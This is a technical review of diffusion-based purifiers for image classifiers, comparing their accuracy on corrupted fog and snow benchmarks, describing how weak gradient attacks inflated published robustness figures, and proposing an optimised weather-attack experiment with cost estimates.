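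The randomness might even hinder optimised fog less than it hinders a pixel attack. At $t^* = 0.15$, averaged noise of 0.016 hardly alters a fog shift of 0.2, so the fog that reaches the classifier should look similar in each run. The gradients for the fog's broadest settings may therefore agree across runs, which would make them easier to estimate. The redrawn details of the object would still vary, and only an attack through the full purifier can show which effect is stronger.

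## Testing purifiers on random fog and snow

Testing a purifier on random fog and snow requires no attack. The tester runs a classifier on ready-made ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C pictures, with and without the purifier in front of it, and compares the two accuracies. This comparison is harder to make from published results, because most papers report only an average over all the corruptions, and some leave out the accuracy without a purifier.

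### How to run the test

1. Fix the classifier, the diffusion model, the noise level $t^*$, the number of denoising steps and any guidance strength before looking at a test corruption.
2. Draw a random sample of pictures once, and use the same ones for every condition.
3. Measure accuracy on the clean pictures with and without the purifier.
4. Do the same for each of the 15 corruptions at each of the five severities.
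5. Report fog and snow at every severity, next to the average over all corruptions.

A tester who also plans to attack the defence should use the same settings for both tests, because changing $t^*$ changes the defence. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four spare corruptions for tuning.

ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels on a side and must be resized for the usual ImageNet diffusion model, which works at 256. Resizing can itself change a classifier's accuracy, so the run without the purifier should include the same resizing.

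The clean pictures show how much accuracy the purifier costs when there is nothing to remove. Write $\Delta_c$ for the change in accuracy that the purifier $P$ causes on corruption $c$:

$$\Delta_c = \mathrm{Acc}_c(f \circ P) - \mathrm{Acc}_c(f)$$

Suppose a purifier lowers accuracy from 76% to 70% on clean pictures and from 40% to 37% on foggy ones. Then $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is −6 points and $\Delta_{\text{fog}}$ is −3. The accuracy gap between clean and foggy pictures shrinks from 36 points to 33, so the classifier is less sensitive to fog, but it misclassifies more foggy pictures than it did without the purifier.

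Many papers test only a few hundred pictures because purification takes so much computing time. Gao and colleagues measured 31.7 seconds per picture for DiffPure on one graphics card. At that speed, purifying all of ImageNet-C, which has 75 copies of each of 50,000 pictures, would take nearly four years. Purifying 500 pictures for each of fog and snow at each of five severities would take 44 hours.

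### The published fog and snow scores

| Dataset and severity | Classifier | Pictures per corruption | Purifier | Fog, before → after | Snow, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, probably all five | WideResNet | Not stated | Score-based, no added noise | 87.9% → 87.9% | 83.9% → 84.0% | 71.9% → 80.5% |
| Same | Same | Not stated | Score-based, noise 0.1 | 87.9% → 64.1% | 83.9% → 80.7% | 71.9% → 76.3% |
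| Same | Same | Not stated | Score-based, noise 0.25 | 87.9% → 63.0% | 83.9% → 83.1% | 71.9% → 77.5% |
| Same | Same | Not stated | Score-based, full noise only if the score is large | 87.9% → 76.5% | 83.9% → 84.9% | 71.9% → 79.0% |
| Same | Same | Not stated | Score-based, trained with AugMix, no added noise | 87.9% → 87.6% | 83.9% → 87.7% | 71.9% → 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C, not stated | WideResNet | 512 | PDDA | ? → 87.1% | ? → 85.9% | ? → 84.1% |
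| ImageNet-C, 5 | ResNet-50 | 512 stated, about 100 likely | DiffPure | ? → 26.5% | ? → 26.5% | ? → 22.1% |
| ImageNet-C, 5 | ResNet-50 | Probably 50,000 | Diffusion-driven adaptation | ? → 44.6% | ? → 24.2% | ? → 29.7% |
| ImageNet-C, 5 | ResNet-50 | 512 stated, about 100 likely | PDDA | ? → 41.4% | ? → 34.3% | ? → 38.3% |

*The first five rows come from Yoon and colleagues, the rest from Song, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Two Simple Principles for Diffusion-Based Test-Time Adaptation*. A question mark means that the comparison has no matching score without a purifier.*

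The severity in the first five rows is inferred from the WideResNet's score in fog without a purifier, which is 87.9%. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network scored 90.0% over all five severities and 74.3% at severity 5, so 87.9% looks like an average over severities.

### Noise gains and fog losses on CIFAR-10-C

When it adds no noise, the purifier of Yoon and colleagues leaves fog and snow almost unchanged, though it raises accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.9% to 91.4%. Adding noise of 0.25 before purification lowers accuracy by 25 points in fog and 27 points under reduced contrast, but by less than one point in snow.

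Reducing the noise from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the purified network's accuracy on clean pictures from 86.1% to 93.1%, but raises its fog accuracy by only one point.

The average gives a different impression, because three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise.

| Purifier | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 79.3% | 71.9% |
| No added noise | 84.6% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
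| Noise 0.25 | 84.7% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

*Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, calculated from the scores of Yoon and colleagues.*

Without added noise, 98% of the improvement in the average comes from the noise corruptions. With added noise, the average rises by 5.6 points even though the classifier gets worse on the other twelve corruptions taken together.

One weather score in the 0.25 row of the published results seems to be wrong. The four individual scores average 79.5%, but Yoon and colleagues report a weather average of 78.0%, and only 78.0% fits their overall average. If only one score is wrong, it is about 6 points too high. The brightness score is the most likely error, because at 93.0% it is well above the purified network's clean accuracy. If the error is in the snow score instead, purification lowers accuracy in snow by about 7 points rather than one.

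The same set of results includes two adversarially trained networks, and their pattern of strengths is strikingly close to that of the noisy purifier.

| Defence | Clean | Fog | Snow | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 87.9% | 83.9% | 75.2% |
| Purifier, noise 0.25 | 86.1% | 63.0% | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 84.9% | 60.3% | 80.4% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 49.0% |

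All three defences lose about 23 to 25 points when clear pictures are replaced with foggy ones, while the undefended network loses 8. In snow they lose 3 to 5 points, while the undefended network loses 12. The purifier was never trained on attacks, but it has almost the same weakness on weather as the networks that were. A plausible reason is that the injected noise destroys the fine detail that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore.

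Purification may therefore do little to help a network that is already robust. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023) used DiffPure to purify the inputs to seven CIFAR-10 classifiers and measured their average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Classifier | No purifier | DiffPure | Guided purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet | 75.6% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
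| Four L-infinity-trained networks | 81.4% to 83.9% | 82.0% to 84.2% | 81.6% to 84.3% |
| L2-trained, smaller | 88.0% | 86.4% | 88.7% |
| L2-trained, larger | 89.2% | 87.1% | 89.9% |

DiffPure raises the ordinary network's accuracy by 6.3 points and that of each L-infinity-trained network by less than one point, but it lowers the accuracy of both L2-trained networks. Kollovieh and colleagues' guided purifier starts from pure noise and guides each denoising step towards the input image. It raises accuracy for all seven networks, but by less than one point for the robust ones.

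They say that purification makes the ordinary network competitive with adversarially trained ones. This is true for the L-infinity-trained networks, but the L2-trained networks without a purifier are at least 4 points better than the purified ordinary network.

The ordinary network's gain could come entirely from noise corruptions, so it doesn't show that DiffPure helps in fog. Its average over 15 scores rose by 6.3 points, or 94 points in total. In the experiments of Yoon and colleagues, scores on the three noise corruptions alone rose by a total of 127 points. Noise could also explain why the robust networks gain so little. The TRADES network already scores 79.2% under Gaussian noise, so purification has much less noise damage to undo than on an ordinary network.

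### DiffPure and guided purification on ImageNet-C

Gao and colleagues compared their diffusion-driven adaptation with DiffPure on severity 5 corruptions. They ran DiffPure at $t^* = 0.15$, the noise level Nie and colleagues chose for attacks on ImageNet. *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later tested a third method on the same five classifiers.

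| Classifier | Clean, no purifier | Corrupted, no purifier | DiffPure | Diffusion-driven adaptation, purified picture only | Diffusion-driven adaptation, both pictures | Corruption editor, both pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 18.7% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 34.2% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 33.1% | 24.8% | 34.6% | 40.0% | 41.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 39.3% | 28.8% | 39.3% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
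| Swin-B | 83.4% | 40.5% | 28.9% | 38.6% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9% | 45.6% | 32.7% | 42.8% | 49.4% | 49.8% |

*Mean accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. "Both pictures" means that the method averages the classifier's outputs on the original and the purified picture.*

DiffPure lowers every classifier's average accuracy, and the better classifiers lose more. ResNet-50 loses 1.9 points, while ConvNeXt-B loses 12.9. A weak classifier already gets most of these pictures wrong, so it has fewer correct answers to lose.

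Guidance makes purification much more useful, though mainly for weak classifiers. Using only the purified picture, diffusion-driven adaptation gains 9.7 points for ResNet-50, gains nothing for ConvNeXt-T, and loses 2.8 points for ConvNeXt-B. All the benefit for the three strongest classifiers comes from also using the unpurified picture.

Gao and colleagues average the two outputs partly because of fog. They report that diffusion alone causes large drops in accuracy on fog and contrast, and that averaging prevents these drops. In their example pictures, the diffusion model removes fine noise but fails to restore foggy and snowy scenes. Gao and colleagues, too, suspect that the model treats such pictures as natural. In fog, then, averaging works by reducing the purifier's influence.

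Song and colleagues' scores fit this account. In fog, diffusion-driven adaptation scores 44.6% and DiffPure 26.5%, but only diffusion-driven adaptation also uses the original foggy image. In snow, their scores are similar, at 24.2% and 26.5%.

PDDA, the method of Song and colleagues, also averages over both pictures. It adds guidance to the denoising in two ways, by keeping each patch's features in the diffusion network's hidden layers similar to the original's and by limiting how much the pixels change. It scores 34.3% in snow, better than diffusion-driven adaptation, and 41.4% in fog, slightly worse. Without matching scores for the undefended ResNet-50, we can't tell from any of these numbers whether purification helped.

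In the same results, DiffPure also does badly on ImageNet-C's noise corruptions, scoring 5.1% under Gaussian noise, 7.1% under shot noise and 11.2% under impulse noise. This is surprising for a method built on a denoiser, but the amount of noise may explain it. The heaviest Gaussian noise in the ImageNet-C code has a standard deviation of 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale. DiffPure at $t^* = 0.15$ adds another 0.26, which brings the total to √(0.38² + 0.26²) = 0.46. The denoiser runs as if the total were only 0.26, so it stops while much of the noise remains. The score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues estimates the remaining noise at every step and adjusts the step size to it, which may be why it does so much better on noisy pictures.

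Gao and colleagues found that guidance also helps under shot noise, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 19.5% to 48.7% when they use only the purified picture. Under glass blur, it lowers accuracy slightly, from 13.9% to 12.0%.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, tested milder corruptions, at severity 3, and found DiffPure further behind.

| Classifier | No purifier | DiffPure | Diffusion-driven adaptation | GDA |
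|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.3% | 15.8% | 38.9% | 41.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 59.6% | 47.2% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Swin-T | 54.3% | 35.7% | 49.7% | 59.4% |

These results probably understate DiffPure's accuracy. With ResNet-50 it scored 15.8%, below the 16.8% that Gao and colleagues measured at severity 5, even though the undefended network was twice as accurate in this test as in theirs. Tsai and colleagues gave every method only 10 denoising steps, which may have lowered the older methods' accuracy.

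GDA guides the denoising with three signals: similarity to a text prompt such as "photo-realistic", measured with CLIP; patch-by-patch similarity to the original picture; and the classifier's confidence on several altered copies of the result. If the classifier is less confident on the finished picture than on the original, GDA keeps the original.

Tsai and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than the others on all 15 corruptions, including fog and snow. The text prompt is unlikely to explain the improvement on fog, because a photograph of a foggy street is already photo-realistic. The classifier's certainty is a more plausible cause, since it favours images the classifier can recognise, with or without fog.

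Updating the classifier can work better against fog and snow than purifying the picture. Tent adjusts a few of the network's parameters on each batch of test pictures. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, it scores 54% to 62% in severity 5 fog and 43% to 47% in snow, above every purifier. But Tent needs large, well-mixed batches. Gao and colleagues found that its average for ResNet-50 fell from 37.8% to 10.4% when the pictures arrived sorted by class. Order doesn't affect a purifier, because it handles each picture separately.

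### Purifiers that have seen similar damage

The corruption editor of Oh and colleagues has the best averages at severity 5 in the table for five classifiers. They started from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, and trained it on pairs of clean and deliberately damaged ImageNet photographs with the instruction "Clean the image". A faster version needs four denoising steps. It produces four edited copies of a picture in 0.14 seconds, so 50,000 pictures take about two hours on one graphics card, but the scores in the table use eight copies.

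The results depend heavily on the kind of damage used in training. With ResNet-50, the slower version of the editor averages 20.4% on ImageNet-C, less than 2 points above using no purifier, when it trains only on the usual alterations from SimSiam, a self-supervised learning method. Training on PixMix, whose patterns include fractals, gives 28.2%, and combining the two gives 30.5%.

PixMix doesn't contain the ImageNet-C fog program, but both use fractal patterns. ImageNet-C draws its clouds of fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces a fractal. A high fog score for this editor would therefore be weaker evidence of generalisation than the same score for DiffPure, whose diffusion model was trained only on ordinary photographs.

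The editor's results on ImageNet-C̄ suggest that it learned something more general than the ImageNet-C corruptions. This benchmark has ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. The four-copy editor raises ResNet-50's accuracy on it from 25.8% to 47.1%, compared with 29.4% for diffusion-driven adaptation and 19.8% for DiffPure. Unlike ImageNet-C, this benchmark is of little use for measuring robustness to weather.

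The score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues also improved in snow when trained on pictures altered with AugMix, gaining 3.8 points, but it lost 0.3 points in fog. The choice of alterations can thus help with one kind of weather and not another, so a paper should list them next to its results.

### Averages that change the ranking

PDDA scores 8.6 points higher than diffusion-driven adaptation on the ImageNet-C average but 3.2 points lower on fog. Nearly half of its lead on the average comes from the three noise corruptions. If the two fog scores are accurate, someone who used the average to choose a purifier for foggy conditions would pick the worse one.

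Averages from different papers are even less comparable. With the same type of classifier, DiffPure averages 81.9% on CIFAR-10-C in the experiments of Kollovieh and colleagues but 62.4% in those of Song and colleagues. The second average covers 19 corruptions because it includes the four intended for tuning. Those four alone can't plausibly explain a gap this large, so the severity or the purifier's settings probably differ too.

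### Settings chosen after seeing the test

Purifiers have several adjustable settings, and their best values depend on the corruption. In the experiments of Yoon and colleagues, adding no noise works best for fog, a noise level of 0.1 for frost, and 0.25 for impulse noise and glass blur. The best of these three settings averages 80.5% accuracy across the corruptions. Choosing the best setting separately for each corruption would raise the reported average to 83.1%, which no single purifier in the comparison achieves.

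It is also tempting to tune the guidance for each corruption. In diffusion-driven adaptation, one setting controls how much the guidance blurs the pictures it compares. Doubling the blur from the standard value raises ResNet-50's accuracy on elastic distortion from 32.3% to 41.6%, but lowers it on shot noise from 48.7% to 40.4%. Gao and colleagues used one value for all the corruptions.

Other papers are less strict. Tsai and colleagues use different guidance weights for each benchmark. Kollovieh and colleagues set the guidance strength to 10 for attacks on CIFAR-10 and to 40 for corrupted pictures with robust classifiers. Song and colleagues chose PDDA's $t^*$, which here controls the comparison of features rather than the amount of noise added, by looking at how well it restored corrupted pictures. These choices make the results weaker evidence of how purifiers handle weather that their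 designers did not foresee, though they don't prove that anyone tuned a purifier on its test scores.

### How many pictures are enough

If a purified classifier gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen pictures right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 26.5% accuracy on 500 foggy pictures, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.265 × 0.735/500) = 3.9 points, which gives an interval from 22.6% to 30.4%. With all 50,000 pictures, the margin would be about 0.4 points.

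DiffPure's fog score of 26.5% was probably measured on far fewer than the 512 pictures per corruption that Song and colleagues report. With 512 pictures, 135 correct answers would give 26.4% and 136 would give 26.6%. All 15 of their DiffPure scores on ImageNet-C match whole numbers out of 98, and all 15 PDDA scores match whole numbers out of 99. With 98 pictures, the confidence interval for DiffPure in fog runs from about 18% to 35%.

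If the samples are treated as independent, PDDA leads DiffPure by 14.9 ± 13.1 points in fog and 7.8 ± 12.8 points in snow. The lead in fog is probably real, but the lead in snow could be due to chance. The scores for diffusion-driven adaptation don't fit a sample of this size. They probably come from the full test set, because their average equals the 29.7% that Gao and colleagues published.

A tester can get more out of a small sample by comparing the two runs picture by picture. Suppose that a classifier labels 250 of 500 foggy pictures correctly without a purifier and 230 with it, a loss of 4 points. If the two runs used different pictures, the margin would be 6.2 points and the loss could easily be chance. Now suppose that they used the same pictures, and that the purifier spoiled $b = 60$ correct answers and repaired $c = 40$ wrong ones. The margin for the difference is then

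$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{60 + 40 - 400/500}}{500} \approx 3.9 \text{ points}$$

The interval runs from a loss of 7.9 points to a loss of 0.1, so the purifier probably does some harm. Publishing $b$ and $c$ lets readers repeat the calculation. Purifying the same 500 pictures several times with new random numbers is also worthwhile, but it reduces only the uncertainty from the purifier's randomness. The tester needs more pictures to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of pictures.

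## Testing purifiers against optimised attacks

An attacker who knows about a purifier can design fog that still misleads the classifier after purification. Running such an attack correctly is much harder than attacking a classifier alone, and weak attacks have made purifiers look far more robust than they are.

### Why the attack must include the purifier

An attack optimised without the purifier reveals little about the defence. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) optimised small pixel changes against an ordinary classifier of house-number photographs, then placed the purifier DiffPure in front of it. The defended classifier labelled 91.5% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 93.9% of clean ones. The changes were tuned to a classifier that received raw pictures, so they lost most of their effect after purification.

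A weather attack on the whole defence has to pass through three programs. The weather program $A$ draws fog or snow with settings $\delta$, the purifier $P$ cleans the result using random numbers $\xi$, and the classifier $f$ labels it. The gradient for the settings is then

$$\nabla_\delta L = \Big(\frac{\partial A}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{\partial P}{\partial x'}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat{x}}L$$

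where $x'$ is the weathered picture and $\hat{x}$ the purified one. The middle factor describes how the purified picture responds to changes in the weathered one, and it causes most of the difficulty.

Memory is part of the difficulty. At its ImageNet setting, DiffPure runs a large network 150 times in a row, and ordinary software for computing gradients stores the internal values of every run. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and uses the same amount of memory for any number of steps. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. Gradient checkpointing instead saves only the picture after each denoising step and recomputes the internal values when it needs them, which takes extra time. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 0.8 megabytes, so 150 of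 them fit easily on a graphics card.

Randomness is the other obstacle, because DiffPure draws new noise each time and a change that misleads the classifier in one run may fail in the next. When Liu and Wei computed pixel attacks on the same pictures with different random numbers, the resulting changes had an average correlation of only 0.08.

### EOT and BPDA

Attackers deal with the noise by averaging. Expectation over transformation (EOT) purifies the same picture $N$ times with fresh random numbers and uses the mean gradient:

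$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_\delta\, L\big(f(P(A(x,\delta),\xi_k)),\,y\big)$$

Averaging the gradient over 20 runs shrinks its random part to 1/√20, or 22%, of its size in a single run. Liu and Wei object that the attack is still suboptimal, because the attacker has optimised for the average over noise draws and the defence will use one particular draw. Their expectation-over-transformation (EOT) attacks had a correlation of 0.17 with attacks optimised for a known draw. But an attacker outside the laboratory usually can't know the draw, so the average is the realistic target.

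Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids differentiating through the purifier. The attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass, but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient, usually one that returns its input unchanged. With that function, BPDA assumes that brightening a patch by 0.1 before purification also brightens it by 0.1 afterwards.

This assumption is poor for fine pixel patterns, because the denoiser removes most of them. It may be better for broad fog, which should pass through almost intact, so BPDA could be a stronger attack with fog than it has been with pixel changes. BPDA would still not account for any effect of the fog on how the diffusion model redraws the object.

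### How weak attacks inflated the results

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that alter the picture or the network during classification. All nine were less robust to L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 than reported, and four made the underlying network less robust than it was without the defence. Accuracy under attack for the score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues, which also lost 25 points in random fog, fell from a reported 69.7% to 33.7%. Another purifier's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, although it took 518 times as long to run as the plain classifier.

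A testing mistake that is easy to repeat made SODEF, one of the nine, look more robust than it was. Its developers used AutoAttack to generate images that would fool a similar network, then tested SODEF on them. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of the test images were unaltered. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on these images and 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used an attack that altered every image.

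DiffPure's results fell similarly. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, using 20 EOT samples and adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate", a shortened purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so that its gradient fits in memory. They optimised each attack image against the shortened purifier, then tested it on the full one. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.8% under this attack, compared with 74.4% when they used adjoint gradients. GDMP, a purifier that uses the incoming image to guide its denoising, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

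The choice of attack also mattered. With the better gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for testing diffusion purifiers, even though AutoAttack is the standard test for adversarially trained networks.

Li and colleagues then computed the full gradient with checkpointing, using 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples per step. DiffPure kept 45.8% accuracy on 512 images. Doubling the samples gave 45.6% and doubling the steps gave 46.2%, so adding more of either no longer helped the attacker. Lee and Kim's similar result also makes a figure of about 46% fairly credible for a single purification under this type of attack.

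Stronger attacks also change how much randomness appears to help purification. Nie and colleagues found that replacing random denoising with a deterministic version lowered robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. Under the stronger attack of Li and colleagues, random denoising kept 45.8% and deterministic denoising 41.2%, so most of the apparent benefit of randomness had arisen because the earlier attack worked poorly against noise.

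Even on the lower figures, purification does better than adversarial training against attacks in unfamiliar norms. In the tests of Li and colleagues, a network trained on L-infinity attacks kept 70.7% accuracy under that attack but only 8.5% under L1 and 29.0% under L2. DiffPure kept 42.2%, 44.3% and 60.8% respectively, which is worse under L-infinity but much more even across the three. All three are norm-bounded pixel attacks, so this evenness is only weak evidence about how DiffPure would handle fog.

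### What counts as a successful attack

More recent disagreement is partly about how to score a random defence. With DiffPure, the same attacked picture can be labelled correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, yet most papers purify the final picture only once. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that a single run is too noisy a measure. They report two other measures: whether the classifier is right in all ten of ten runs, and whether it is right in a majority of them.

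Suppose that an attacked picture gets the correct label in 90% of runs. It has a 90% chance of passing a single-run test and almost always passes a majority vote over ten runs, but it has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing if all ten runs must be correct. Requiring every run to be correct makes sense when an attacker can keep resubmitting a picture, for example to a spam filter. A majority vote tests a different defence, which runs the purifier ten times to classify each picture.

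Kassis and colleagues also corrected errors in earlier gradient code. In some programs, rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. Others left out the extra route by which the input image affects a guided purifier. Under the every-run rule, DiffPure kept 36.9% accuracy against an earlier full-gradient attack and 17.2% against the corrected one.

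| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, L-infinity budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| PGD with EOT, shortened purifier for the gradients | 46.8% |
| PGD with EOT, full gradients, 200 steps, 20 samples | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack, corrected full gradients, majority of ten runs | 39.5% |
| PGD, attacker knows the random numbers | 23.7% |
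| AutoAttack, corrected full gradients, right in every run | 17.2% |

*The first two rows come from Nie and colleagues, and the next two from Lee and Kim and from Li and colleagues. Kassis and colleagues measured the majority and every-run figures, and Liu and Wei measured the remaining one. The classifiers are not all the same size.*

The last four rows are more consistent than they look. When Kassis and colleagues purified the final picture only once, DiffPure kept 48.1% after just ten attack steps, close to the 45.8% of Li and colleagues. The every-run figure from Kassis and colleagues is lower partly because they check ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps, so a picture may have to pass 1,000 runs. A picture that fails on average once in 200 runs has less than a 1% chance of passing them all. A fair control would put clean pictures through the same number of runs.

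Defenders have continued to report progress. The best version of *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which repairs the relations between patches of an image, kept 62.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples. Its higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.8%, is consistent with Lee and Kim's warning about that attack.

There is also reason to be cautious about the 62.1%, because each purification step, as the paper describes it, moves the pixels by the sign of a gradient. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so even an exact gradient gives the attacker no information about how to influence these moves. An attack that replaced the sign with a smooth approximation would be a better test, as would the low-frequency attack that Kassis and colleagues used on DiffPure.

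### Smooth, low-frequency changes

Kassis and colleagues reasoned that purification noise easily hides sharp changes to individual pixels, but that changes shared by neighbouring pixels should survive it. They optimised such smooth changes against the whole defence, limiting perceptual distance rather than a pixel norm.

Even with a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy under the smooth changes was 0% with all three ImageNet classifiers and 2.7% to 3.1% on CIFAR-10. Under the norm-bounded attack, its majority-vote accuracy was 39.5% on CIFAR-10 and roughly 30% to 33% on ImageNet. GDMP's accuracy under the smooth changes was at most 0.4%.

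This is the most relevant result for fog, which also changes neighbouring pixels together. It doesn't prove that smoothness alone caused the collapse. The perceptual limit may have allowed larger pixel changes than the L-infinity budget did, and Kassis and colleagues didn't run a sharp-edged attack under the same perceptual limit. The smooth attack can also shape its changes around the object, which a fog attack can't do because it can only add cloud patterns.

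### Warping, blur and occlusion

Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure on the warping attack StAdv, with a budget of 0.05 and 20 EOT samples. DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% and 7.8% for networks trained on L-infinity and L2 attacks. A network trained on StAdv reached 53.9%, so DiffPure did about as well without having seen the attack. But the test used the adjoint gradients that had inflated DiffPure's other results, and even with them DiffPure did about 15 points worse on warping than on pixel changes.

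Nan and colleagues provide the widest comparison, between DiffPure and NAPPure, their purifier that estimates the settings of a known kind of change.

| Change and budget | No purifier | DiffPure | NAPPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: blur, 5 × 5 pixels | 9.6% | 59.4% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10: patch, 7 × 7 pixels | 10.7% | 69.7% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10: warping, up to 3 pixels | 0.0% | 23.1% | 48.2% |
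| CIFAR-10: pixel changes, 8/255 | 0.0% | 79.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet: blur, 15 × 15 pixels | 11.3% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet: patch, 50 × 50 pixels | 7.8% | 43.0% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet: warping, up to 1.2 pixels | 0.0% | 7.8% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet: pixel changes, 4/255 | 0.0% | 46.9% | 60.2% |

*Robust accuracy. The blur attack may change each weight of an even blur by up to 0.025. The warping limit applies before the attack smooths the movements. Patches cover about 5% of the picture.*

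The attack was probably weak. Nan and colleagues call it white-box, meaning the attacker knows the defence, but their stated objective contains only the classifier, and they don't report a number of EOT samples. DiffPure scores 79.1% on pixel changes, far above the 45.8% that Li and colleagues measured at the same budget. The purifier scores in the table are therefore probably upper bounds.

DiffPure's accuracy under warping is 23.1% on CIFAR-10 and 7.8% on ImageNet. These figures are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could only lower them, so they are good evidence that DiffPure is vulnerable to warping. Its 69.7% accuracy under a small patch is also an upper bound, which makes it much weaker evidence of robustness. The ImageNet blur results are hard to interpret because a uniform 15 × 15 blur already destroys a lot of detail, and there is no unoptimised blur for comparison.

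NAPPure more than doubles DiffPure's accuracy under warping on both datasets, so knowing the kind of change helps. On traffic signs, it also raises accuracy from 61.5% to 86.9% under blur and from 46.3% to 74.2% under patches. But Nan and colleagues also tuned each version's weights on validation pictures attacked with the same kind of change. The version that covers all four kinds was only 25.4% accurate under warping on CIFAR-10, barely more than DiffPure.

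### What to expect from fog and snow

None of these evaluations includes the optimised fog or snow of ImageNet-UA, so any prediction about them is an inference from other attacks.

Judging from the nearest evidence, DiffPure most likely adds little protection against optimised fog at the medium budget. Broad brightness changes should survive the noise it adds, its accuracy on random fog is low, and optimised smooth changes reduce its accuracy to almost nothing. This is uncertain mainly because the object details that DiffPure redraws vary from run to run.

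The effect of purification on snow attacks is harder to predict. An attacker could avoid the very small flakes that purification weakens and use larger or brighter ones. The patch results suggest that a diffusion model can cope with some hidden content, but they came from a weak attack with the patch fixed in one place, whereas snow damages the whole picture.

### A test for optimised fog and snow

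The missing experiment could use DiffPure at $t^* = 0.15$ with an ordinary ResNet-50, on 512 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. The budgets would be the revised benchmark's low, medium and high levels for fog and for snow. At every level, the tester would measure accuracy on these sets of pictures:

| Pictures | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Clean | Shows what the purifier costs when there is no weather |
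| Random weather at the full budget | Separates the amount of weather from its design |
| Weather optimised against the classifier alone | Shows whether the purifier spoils an attack that ignores it |
| Weather optimised against purifier and classifier together | Estimates worst-case accuracy |

The first three sets also need a run without the purifier.

The main attack would proceed as follows:

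1. Draw weather on the picture with the current settings.
2. Purify the result 20 times with fresh noise, classify each copy, and average the gradients of the loss with respect to the weather settings.
3. Move the settings in the direction that raises the average loss and pull them back within the budget.
4. Repeat for 100 steps, then keep the final settings.
5. Purify the final picture ten more times with noise that the attack has not used.

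The last step gives the average accuracy of a single run, the accuracy of a majority vote, and the share of pictures labelled correctly every time. The tester should also purify the control pictures ten times, since some clean pictures will fail in one run out of ten.

An adversarially trained ResNet-50, which kept 15.6% accuracy under medium snow, is a useful comparison. With 512 pictures, the margin of error for a figure like that is about 3 percentage points. Human raters should also judge the same pictures.

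It would also be worth recording how closely the gradients from different noise draws agree, since close agreement would let the attacker use fewer EOT samples.

### The cost

One level of the main attack needs 512 × 100 × 20 = 1,024,000 passes through the purifier. At the ImageNet setting, each pass calls the denoising network 150 times, for a total of about 154 million calls, not counting the gradient computation. The ten final purifications add only 5,120 passes.

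*AMRM-Pure* reports 81.54 seconds for DiffPure on ImageNet with a batch size of 32 on one A40 graphics card. If that is the time for a whole batch, each picture takes about 2.5 seconds, and a million passes take 30 days. Checkpointing runs every step forwards twice, and computing the gradient typically takes about as long as two more forward runs, so each level would take closer to four months. All six levels would take about two years on one card or three months on eight. At the 31.7 seconds per picture that Gao and colleagues measured, the six levels would take about twelve times as long.

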